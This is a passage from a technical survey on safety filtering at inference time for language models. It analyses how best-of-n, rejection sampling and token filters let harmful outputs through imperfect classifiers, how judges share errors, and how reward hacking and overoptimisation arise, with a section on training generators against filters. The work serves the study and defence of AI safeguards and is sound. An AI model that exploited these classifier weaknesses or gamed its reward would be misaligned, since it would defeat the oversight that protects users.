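If the base model produces a harm once in ten thousand responses and the divergence is 1.84 nats, the bound on its rate under guided decoding is (1.84 + 0.69)/9.21, or 27%. This bound is nearly tight, because solving the original inequality exactly gives 26%, and there is a distribution that reaches that rate. It multiplies the probability of every harmful response by about 2,600 and reduces the probability of every other response by about a quarter.

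Best-of-n cannot do anything like this, because it returns a harmful response only if at least one of its n draws is harmful, and the probability of that is at most n × ε. With 16 draws the limit is 0.16%, even if the guide gives harmful responses its highest scores. The limit rises with n, reaching 10% at n = 1,000, and a mistaken guide can make the output worse well before the limit becomes useless.

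The two figures describe the same sampler but differ because KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so a few responses can become thousands of times likelier if most of the others barely change. The bound n × ε comes from the largest ratio, since best-of-n never makes any response more than n times likelier. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) gives the exact link between the two, which is that a KL budget caps the factor by which any event's probability can grow if the log-ratio stays close to its average. The probability that it strays has to be added to the result. If the log-ratio were always exactly 1.84, the factor would be 6.3 and the harm in the example could reach only 0.06%.

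The largest ratio is easy to find for several methods. For a harm with ε = 0.0001, the table gives the resulting limit, which holds however badly the guide scores that harm.

| Method | Largest factor | Harm at most |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing again, guide accepts 90% of draws | 1.11 | 0.011% |
| Token filter that keeps at least 99% of the probability at each of 200 tokens | 7.5 | 0.075% |
| Best-of-16, ordinary or soft | 16 | 0.16% |
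| Best-of-Poisson, 16 draws on average | 16 | 0.16% |
| Tilt with β = 0.2, scores from 0 to 1 | 148 | 1.5% |
| Unknown method with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats | no fixed limit | 26% |

The token filter's limit depends heavily on how much the filter removes, because the factors for successive tokens multiply. Each token at which the filter keeps only half of the probability can double the limit, and after fourteen such tokens the limit for this harm exceeds 100%. For rejection sampling, the factor is one divided by the acceptance rate on the prompt, so an acceptance rate of 1% allows a hundredfold increase in the harm's probability.

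Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence a better constraint than some alternatives because it penalises making a very unlikely action likely, and because an outcome with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability at any finite divergence. Both points are correct, but "very unlikely" has to mean extremely unlikely. If we know only that the KL divergence is 1.84 nats, we can guarantee that a harm stays below 1% only if its base probability is below about 10⁻⁸². A single long text can be that improbable, but a whole category of harmful advice is very unlikely to be. To guarantee that a harm with a base probability of one in ten thousand stays below 1%, the KL limit would have to be about 0.036 nats, which is less than the dog example needs to remove its poison answer.

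The penalty version of the budget has a related weakness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where extremely large errors are not rare enough for the penalty to offset. Moving a tiny amount of probability to a response with an enormous mistaken score adds little divergence but raises the average score. Guides that return a probability avoid this case because their scores cannot exceed 1.

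### Measured costs in helpfulness

The KL divergence also doesn't show which qualities will suffer. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) scored responses by helpfulness minus weighted harmfulness, and used a small set of prompts to find the lowest weight that keeps average harmfulness within a limit. For best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B, they tightened this limit step by step, with lower numbers meaning less harm.

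| Limit on average harmfulness | Weight required | Harmfulness reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none suffices | – |

The formula gives the same upper bound on the KL divergence in every row, 2.05 nats, because it depends only on n. But the weight changes how the sampler chooses a response. At a weight of zero the choice depends only on helpfulness, and at 17.4 helpfulness has almost no effect. No weight can meet the last limit, because best-of-20 can only choose among responses the base model generates.

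Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on 1,024 prompts, using separate reward and cost models to grade the results. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, best-of-n with the calibrated weight had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The token-level methods, including ARGS and a version of controlled decoding, were more harmless but less helpful than the starting model. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better than all of them.

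The measured loss of helpfulness depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini rated best-of-n almost the same whether the weight on harm was zero, calibrated or excessive. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini not clearly separating helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence still supports the ranking of methods better than any exact figure for lost helpfulness.

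### Measured costs in computation

Best-of-16 generates sixteen responses for every one it returns. Generating them in parallel saves time but not computation. One classifier check takes little computation by comparison. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production classifier that outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", with a median time of 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second. One check in ten took longer than about 60 milliseconds. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 27, 49 and 57 milliseconds per decision for guides with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

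Guides that reason in writing before they decide take far longer. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) measured about 4,400 milliseconds for one such guide, GuardReasoner-8B. The paper's own guide, CoLaGuard, reasons in internal states instead of text and took 236 to 342 milliseconds. *RealGuard* lists the 8-billion-parameter CoLaGuard at 59 milliseconds, so times from different papers are not comparable unless the hardware and settings match.

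A slower guide can be practical for software agents because its checks may take only a small share of the total task time. *StepGuard* (2026) takes about 600 milliseconds to check one step by an agent. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, it made an average of 4.2 checks per task, which took 7% of the total time.

Consulting a guide at each of 200 tokens, with a separate 27-millisecond check each time, would add 5.4 seconds to a response. Guides for token-level methods therefore need to run alongside the base model and reuse their computation on the text so far. In tests by He and colleagues, a trusted model of 1.8 billion parameters ran this way beside Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. The smaller model added 2.6% to the arithmetic per token, and generation took about 1.1 times as long. With a competing method that runs the large model twice for each token, it took 2.0 times as long. The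 low overhead thus depends on the guide being much smaller than the base model.

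## Why drawing again cannot remove a classifier's false passes

Rejection sampling never releases a harmful response if its guide makes no mistakes, however many drafts it discards. But when the guide has false passes, every extra draft is another chance for a harmful response to get through. The simplest case is a guide that passes or fails each draft with fixed error rates. Guides that rank drafts have a further problem, because the highest score may be a mistake.

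### The harmful share of released responses

For a given prompt, let h be the share of the base model's drafts that are harmful. Let f be the false-pass rate, which is the probability that the guide passes a harmful draft, and let t be the probability that it passes a safe one. If the system redraws until a draft passes, then

harmful share of released responses = h × f / (h × f + (1 − h) × t).

The numerator is the probability that a draft is harmful and passes. The denominator is the acceptance rate, the probability that a draft passes.

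If a guide passes 2% of harmful drafts and 95% of safe ones, then on an ordinary prompt, where 5% of drafts are harmful, the formula gives 0.001/0.9035, so 0.11% of released responses are harmful. On a prompt where 99% of drafts are harmful, whether or not an attacker chose it, the formula gives 0.0198/0.0293, so 68% of released responses are harmful.

The guide is equally accurate in both cases. It divides the odds of harm by t/f, here 47.5, which on the second prompt only reduces them from 99:1 to about 2:1. Bringing the harmful share below 1% on that prompt would require a false-pass rate of about one in ten thousand.

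Measured false-pass rates are often well above 2%. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability of harm, on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev passed 30 of them, or 11.2%, with at least 93% confidence. Two open classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 10.9% and 12.4% at settings that left the same share of responses undecided. With a false-pass rate of 11.2%, the harmful shares in the example rise to 0.6% and 92%. Requiring 99% confidence cut Jev's false-pass rate to 1.9% but left 63% of all responses for a second judge to decide. Jev's confident errors were all false passes. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set built from the safety policies of many fields, shows a similar tendency among guard models to miss harm rather than raise false alarms.

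### Refusing or drawing again

The formula assumes that the system keeps drawing until a draft passes. A system that refuses after one failed draft releases a harmful response with probability h × f, which is 2% on the 99% prompt. With a limit of n drafts, the probability is the harmful share from the formula times the chance that at least one draft passes. For 16 drafts on that prompt, the harmful share is 68% and the chance of a pass is 38%, so the probability of releasing a harmful response is 26%.

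| Drafts allowed | Ordinary prompt: harmful | Ordinary prompt: refusal | 99% prompt: harmful | 99% prompt: safe | 99% prompt: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 9.7% | 2.0% | 0.95% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 0.09% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 91.5% |
| 16 | 0.11% | almost 0 | 25.6% | 12.3% | 62.1% |
| no limit | 0.11% | 0 | 67.6% | 32.4% | 0 |

On the ordinary prompt, two extra drafts nearly eliminate refusals and add almost no harm. On the 99% prompt, extra drafts also produce more safe answers, but each safe answer comes with about two harmful ones, whatever the limit on drafts.

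Refusing and redrawing are therefore different safety layers, even when they use the same guide. If the false-pass rate is 2% on every prompt, a system that refuses after one failed draft releases harm at most 2% of the time, because h cannot exceed 1. With 16 drafts, the same argument raises the limit to 32%, and with unlimited drafts it gives no useful limit. A test that scores single responses measures the system that refuses and can greatly understate the harm from systems that redraw.

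Averages over ordinary traffic can hide the difference. Suppose one request in a thousand is like the 99% prompt and the rest are ordinary. If the system refuses after one failure, it releases harmful output on 0.10% of requests, and the rare prompts account for 2% of those releases. Unlimited redrawing raises the total only to 0.18%, but it raises the rare prompts' share to 38%.

### Why later drafts are riskier

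Programmers met this problem earlier, when they used automatic tests to choose among programs written by language models. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, and much larger sets of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Drawing again until a program passes cannot raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model does better than that on its first attempt, the weaker one can't catch up, however many times it draws.

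Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. At lower penalties, the best limit varied a lot because errors increased quickly with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, a difference they could not explain.

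A program that passes after more attempts is more likely to be wrong, because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In one model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy. Llama solves the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore wrong 16% of the time, compared with 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third.

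The same reasoning applies to a safety guide. In the mixed traffic above, the guide rejects 97% of drafts on the rare bad prompts and just under 10% on the ordinary ones, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is bad by about ten. After three rejections, the odds are roughly even. After five, the prompt is almost certainly bad, and a response that passes on the sixth draft has a 52% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.11% for one that passes on the first. A system that refuses after two or three rejections avoids most of this risk and still answers nearly every ordinary request.

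### A general formula for the ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for systems that draw N candidates and submit one at random from those the checker accepts. If a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted, then

probability of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The proof puts the candidates in a random order, so choosing at random among the accepted ones is the same as taking the first accepted one. It therefore makes no difference whether the system draws them one by one or all at once. If a instead stands for "harmful and accepted", the formula gives the harm figures in the table.

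As N grows, the second factor approaches one, so the product approaches a/s. Iyengar shows that this can be far below the chance that at least one draft is good. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers was correct reached 98% with enough samples, while the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stayed near 43%.

The formula also shows how two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. Iyengar found that a wrong program was more likely to pass the HumanEval tests if it came from a stronger model, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more errors among the passing programs of weaker models. Weaker models write many more wrong programs, which can outweigh each one's lower chance of passing. Developers therefore need to measure a safety guide's f again whenever they change the base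 model.

Dividing the drafts more cleverly between prompts does not remove the ceiling. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used records of a related model's past results to decide which problems to attempt more often. On the hardest set, this raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%, but the gain almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. Bae concludes that false acceptances have to be rare compared with the rate of correct answers. The tasks were mathematics, code and formal proofs, but the 99% prompt does not meet that condition either, because the guide's false-pass rate of 2% is twice the share of safe drafts.

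Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, connect the ceiling to coverage. They treat sampling as moving probability from the base model's distribution to a better one, under a budget that limits the average ratio between a response's new and old probability. The shortfall is how much less often the sampler succeeds than the best distribution within the budget. For a system that redraws until the guide accepts, with a generous budget, it is

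shortfall = (1 − s) × (1 − (s/A) × J),

where s now stands for the base model's safe share, as in earlier sections, and A for the acceptance rate. J, known as Youden's index, is t − f. It is 1 for a perfect guide and 0 for one that guesses. On the 99% prompt, s is 0.01, A is 0.0293 and J is 0.93, which gives 68% again.

For samplers that stay within the budget, Mukherjee and colleagues find three regimes for the shortfall. When the budget is tight, the shortfall grows with it, because a perfect guide would make better use of the extra freedom than an imperfect one. In the middle range, the shortfall may fall, depending on the guide's errors. Above that range, it stays constant, which for the 99% prompt means budgets over 100. Their experiments with Qwen3 models closely matched these predictions.

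None of these samplers can refuse. Redrawing until a draft passes is safer than releasing the first draft unchecked, which would be harmful 99% of the time, but it releases 34 times as much harmful output as refusing after one failed draft.

### The harm-floor experiments

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether harm disappears as a filter gets more drafts to choose from. They gave several models innocently framed cybersecurity prompts and prompts from the unsafe part of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Each filter could query the model 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt and then had to choose one output.

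The simplest filter chose the draft with the lowest risk score, which it computed from keywords. Another also took length and signs of confidence into account, and a third used some of its queries to set a threshold for acceptable risk. The simplest filter generally did best, with these rates of harmful output:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
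| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm levels off above zero, at what they call a harm floor. Harm also stayed above zero with a more elaborate filter, which looked for exploit patterns and step-by-step procedures and included a limited self-critique.

If 42% of drafts were harmful on every prompt and the filter made no mistakes, it would return a harmful draft only when all 16 were harmful, about one time in a million. The measured rate fell only to 28%. Either the filter often chose a harmful draft when a safe one was available, or some prompts produced almost nothing but harmful drafts. The overall rates don't show which.

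The evidence for a floor is weaker. In the detailed results, the rate fell by another two or three points between 16 and 64 queries for all nine combinations of model and filter. For the largest model with the simplest filter, that drop was a quarter of the remaining harm. The rate was still falling at the last measurement, so it may level off above zero or keep falling slowly.

The harm labels are a more serious weakness, because they too came from keyword rules. An output counted as harmful if it contained signs of compliance, such as numbered steps or exploit terms, and no strong refusal. Testing a keyword filter against keyword labels is weak evidence of how a trained classifier would do against human judgement. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluation. Automatic labels can be far off even when they come from a capable model. Lee and colleagues found that people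 judged only 13.3% of responses harmful among those that Jev had confidently passed and another classifier had flagged as unsafe or controversial.

The experiments also did not test blocking, because every filter had to release something. Blocking makes a large difference when most drafts are harmful. With the example guide on the 99% prompt, a system that draws 16 times and returns a rejected draft if none passes would release harm 88% of the time, compared with 26% if it refused instead.

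The paper's theoretical claim has the same gap. The claim is that for any fixed number of queries, every filter leaves a positive rate of harm. A filter that always sends a fixed refusal has a rate of zero, so the claim also requires that the filter release one of the model's drafts. Even then, the rate can shrink towards zero as the number of queries grows, so the claim doesn't establish a minimum rate that holds for every number of queries. With a perfect guide on the 99% prompt, the chance that all drafts are harmful is 53% for 64 drafts and 0.004% for 1,000.

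### Do drafts and judges make independent mistakes?

The formulas assume that each draft is an independent trial. Drafts that the base model generates separately from the same prompt meet this assumption, even if many of them are alike, as long as h, f and t are the rates for that prompt. If the input for the next attempt includes the rejected draft, the drafts are no longer independent. Iyengar notes that the formula does not model such dependence.

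A more common error is to rely on averages over many prompts, which are also misleading when estimating the number of draws. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved Iyengar's mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, we would expect the model to solve 96% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Averaging the false-pass rate can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 99% of the drafts for each prompt are harmful and the guide's average false-pass rate is 2%. If the guide misses 2% of the harmful drafts on every prompt, unlimited redrawing releases harm 68% of the time. If it instead misses every harmful draft on 2% of the prompts and none on the others, unlimited redrawing releases harm only 2% of the time overall. That is no more than refusing after one failure, but neither method offers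 protection on the affected prompts. Real guides probably fall somewhere in between. *Poly-Guard* reports large differences in guard models' performance between categories of risk, which suggests that errors cluster by topic. To predict the effect of redrawing, a developer therefore needs to measure f for each prompt.

Adding a second guide and requiring both to pass a draft would lower the false-pass rate from 2% to 0.04% if the second guide had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently. The harmful share on the 99% prompt would then fall from 68% to about 4%. But if the second guide passed half of the harmful drafts that the first one missed, the share would still be about 52%.

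One half is a realistic figure. Lee and colleagues found that, of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If Jev's and Llama-Guard-3's errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about 3 of the 30.

Studies of larger panels point the same way, though on tasks other than safety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

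9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, equating a panel of ten to 3.5 independent judges, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

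More votes can even make the results worse. Iyengar shows that, with enough candidates, a majority vote improves on a single judge only if it lowers f/t, the same ratio that determines the harmful share in the safety formula. On one set of mathematics problems, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, so f/t rose slightly. On a set of difficult science questions, the vote reduced acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter and increased those of correct answers by 7%, so f/t fell and the vote was worthwhile.

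A stronger second judge may not catch the shared misses either. In Lee and colleagues' audit of responses from two models trained with Jev's scores, Jev had confidently passed 10 responses that people judged harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The sample is small, and the two human annotators did not both independently choose the label "harmful" for any of the 10, so some of what the classifiers miss may be borderline for people too.

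## What happens when the highest score is wrong: overoptimisation in best-of-n

A pass/fail guide treats all the drafts it accepts alike, whereas best-of-n picks the one with the highest score. A draft can come top because it is good or because its score is too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions. When bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated it and so overpays.

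The curse appears even if the guide's errors average out to zero. Suppose all drafts are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The guide then overrates the highest-scoring of 10 drafts by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 by 2.5. This is harmless here because the other drafts are just as good. *Overoptimisation*, also called reward hacking, begins when the overrated drafts are worse than the ones they are chosen over.

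The guide's own scores don't reveal overoptimisation. By those scores, the best of n drafts beats a single draft with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 100 drafts. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that this win rate can keep rising while the loss in true quality grows.

### Squared error, coverage and regret

Huang and colleagues relate the loss to three quantities, all defined for a fixed prompt. The *squared error*, ε², is the average of (score − true value)² over the base model's own responses. *Coverage*, C, is the average probability ratio introduced earlier, where the target is a better distribution that the developer would like to match. A high C means poor coverage. *Regret* is the average true value under the better distribution minus the average true value of the sampler's responses.

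If scores and true values lie between 0 and 1, their bound for best-of-n is, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ C × ln(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²),

where N is the number of drafts and has to be at least a constant times C × ln(1/ε).

The first term covers the risk that none of the drafts is good enough, and it falls as 1/N. The second term covers the guide's mistakes. As described earlier, best-of-n raises no response's probability by more than a factor of N, so the guide's average squared error on the returned response is at most N × ε², and its average error is at most √N × ε.

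Suppose 0.25% of the base model's outputs deserve a zero but get the top score from the guide, which scores everything else correctly. Then ε² is 0.0025. The second term is 0.1 for 4 drafts and 0.5 for 100. For 400 drafts it reaches 1, the whole range of true values, so the bound no longer rules anything out. A batch of 400 also contains one misjudged draft on average.

Guides with the same squared error can behave very differently, and the bound has to hold for all of them. The three guides in the next table all have a squared error of 0.0025. Each correctly scores ordinary responses just under 1 but gives overrated ones exactly 1. The table shows the average true value lost by choosing the response with the top score.

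| Guide's mistakes | 4 drafts | 100 drafts | 400 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates 0.25% of responses by 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Overrates 1% of responses by 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Overrates 25% of responses by 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second term of the bound | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Frequent small mistakes cause the most loss at 4 drafts, while rare large ones cause the most at 400. A developer who tested the first guide with 4 drafts would see almost no loss.

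Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can do as badly as the second term suggests. For any number of drafts N and any error ε up to 0.25, there is a case with good coverage in which its regret is about √(N × ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Tuning N helps only up to a point, because whatever value the developer picks, some case with good coverage has a regret of about ε to the power 2/3. The limit for any method that works from samples and scores is of order √(C × ε²), which is lower when ε is small.

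Best-of-n does better when the goal is only to avoid harmful responses. The better distribution is then the conditioned distribution, where the ratio is 1/s for every safe response. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for this case whose first term is about exp(−s × N), which shrinks much faster than 1/N. Prompts with fewer safe responses need more drafts, which increases the risk because the second term grows with the number of drafts. If 90% of the base model's responses are safe, 4 drafts reduce the first term to 0.03, and the second is 0.1. If only 1% are safe, reducing the first term to 0.05 takes about 300 drafts, and the second term is then 0.87.

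### The pessimistic sampler

In best-of-n, N controls both how widely the system searches and how far it trusts the guide. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a sampler they call InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second setting, β, for the degree of trust. It works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Give each response a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
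3. Go through a fresh set of N drafts and accept each one with probability weight/M, where M is the weight of a response with the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted draft. If there is none, return one further draft unchecked.

The weights approximate the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. They grow in proportion to the score, not exponentially as in a tilted distribution, so the largest ratio is roughly 1/β instead of exp(1/β). This cap doesn't depend on N, so drawing more drafts cannot keep raising the probability of a response that the guide overrates.

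If the earlier guide, which gives a score of 1 to the worthless 0.25% of responses, correctly gives all the others 0.9, best-of-400 returns a worthless response 63% of the time. With β = 0.05, the cutoff is about 0.85 and a worthless response has a weight of 3, so the sampler returns one about 0.75% of the time, however large N is. This protection depends on β. At β = 0.0001, the cutoff rises above 0.9 and, with enough drafts, the sampler returns only worthless responses.

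The regret of this sampler is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β,

provided N is large enough for the chosen β. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the limit for any method. A developer usually knows neither ε nor C, and has to tune β on data. The guarantee is also a floor, not a promise of steady improvement. If performance starts above the floor, it can still fall as N grows.

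Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 8,192 drafts per problem. OASST is a weak scorer with 1.4 billion parameters, and ARMO-RM is a stronger one based on an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

| Base model | OASST: best-of-n | OASST: pessimistic | ARMO-RM: best-of-n | ARMO-RM: pessimistic |
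|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak scorer, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than not choosing at all. With the stronger scorer, best-of-n did at least as well as the pessimistic sampler. This comparison favours the sampler, because the sampler used its best value of β while best-of-n used a fixed N. With a well-chosen N, the two performed similarly. Huang and colleagues expected this for answers that are simply right or wrong, where best-of-n has the stronger guarantee.

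*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler rule with a similar cap. The system draws N responses and picks one at random from the top 1/M by score, so no response becomes more than about M times as likely as in a single draw. With the example's guide and M = 16, this rule would return a worthless response about 4% of the time, even if N were in the thousands.

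Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the pessimistic sampler too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally, whether or not the guide is likely to misjudge them. They instead lower the scores of responses that are unfamiliar to the guide. A small network learns to predict the guide's internal features on typical responses, and its prediction error on a new response is the penalty. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B and OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 drafts. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the network had not trained on, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty, and from 17.3% to 1.7% without it.

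The penalty offers little protection against harmful responses of a kind the base model often writes. Those responses are typical of the model, so the penalty for them will be small even if the guide misjudges them.

### Finding the turning point

Knowing how true reward changes with the number of drafts helps in choosing n. Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem about this for methods with a single strength setting, such as n in best-of-n. It applies when raising the setting shifts probability towards higher scores, so that the ratio of a draft's new probability to its old one rises with its score. Under that condition, as the setting increases, average true reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

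As stated, the theorem applies to any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Let u be a response's percentile by the guide's score, and suppose its true value is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. This value rises with the score, falls, and rises again near the top. Under best-of-n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the average true value is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100).

The values are 0.42 for one draft, 0.55 for 4, 0.45 for 25 and 0.58 for 100, so the curve changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. A guide that is reliable except at its very highest scores meets this condition.

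For example, suppose a draft's true value equals its score percentile, except that the highest-scoring 0.25% of drafts are worthless. The selected draft's average true value is 0.50 with one draft and peaks at 0.90 with about 20. It then falls to 0.77 with 100 and 0.37 with 400, which is worse than a single draft.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this peak. It takes a set of responses with both guide scores and true values, and converts the scores to percentiles. For best-of-n, it then solves

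∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

where r(u) is the true value at percentile u. The left side is the rate at which the average true value changes with n, so it is zero at the peak. Standard root-finding gives the answer, which the algorithm rounds to a whole number. Similar equations give the best temperature for soft best-of-n and the best mean for Best-of-Poisson. If the true curve turns more than once, the equation has several solutions, and a developer would need to compare them.

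In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between guide score and true reward for the highest-scoring responses. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 drafts onwards. In another experiment, they trained small guides on preferences generated by a larger reward model, whose scores they also used as the true reward. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found a setting near the peak. When a guide's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was to ignore the guide and use the base model.

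HedgeTune needs true rewards for its one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a stronger but more expensive model could provide them, although any mistakes it shares with the guide would go unnoticed. The method in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which reweights several scorers to mitigate reward hacking, also needs true rewards for its calibration prompts.

### Training the generator to pass the filter

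Best-of-n can make a response at most N times more likely, but training the base model against the guide has no such built-in limit. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) argue that a model trained to avoid being filtered will tend to produce responses that only just pass the guide's threshold, because going further gains it little. Near the threshold, a small error by the guide is enough to change the decision. The argument is plausible, but they did not train such a model to measure where its responses ended up.

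Their remedy, Boundary Guidance, trains the model to stay away from the threshold on either side. Let t be the guide's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe. As t rises, blocking the response becomes more worthwhile and releasing it less so. At a well-chosen threshold, the two actions are equally good. Moving away from the threshold in either direction can only improve the better action or leave it unchanged, so the system does worst at the threshold itself. Ball and Haupt therefore use the reward

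helpfulness + |t − 0.5|.

This formula also rewards responses that are clearly unsafe, on the assumption that the filter will catch them.

Ball and Haupt trained four models on a mix of jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary requests, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the responses the whole system released for harm, from 0 to 3, and helpfulness, from 1 to 4.

| Model | Harm before | Harm after | Change in helpfulness |
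|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |

Much of this improvement may come from the helpfulness reward. Adding the boundary term to that reward clearly reduced harm only for Gemma, from 0.11 to 0.04. With the boundary term alone, the three larger models did about as well as with both, but the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. The results also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models trained on the boundary term alone, only the 14-billion-parameter model improved on both measures.

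One variant made the systems more harmful. For unsafe prompts, it rewarded the model for writing clearly unsafe responses, so that the filter could catch them easily. The filter blocked 305 responses from the 14-billion-parameter model, up from 33, but the model's harm score also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27. The filter still missed some blatant cases, including an offer to help someone cheat in a mathematics exam.

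Staying away from the threshold helps only if the guide is right when it is confident. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could produce more outputs on which the guide is confidently wrong. If the guide is 93% confident that a harmful response is safe, t is 0.07 and the response gets a bonus of 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5.

### Rare and costly mistakes

In safety, the mistakes that matter most are often rare, and the usual measures of a guide's quality give them little weight. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a measure that makes this visible:

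(1/k) × ln(average of exp(k × error²)).

When k is close to zero, this measure is the ordinary average squared error. As k grows, it approaches the largest squared error the guide makes. One guide might overrate 0.25% of responses by 1, and another might overrate 25% of responses by 0.1. Both have an average squared error of 0.0025, but at k = 10 the measure is 0.40 for the first and 0.0026 for the second. Computing the measure still requires examples of the rare mistakes.

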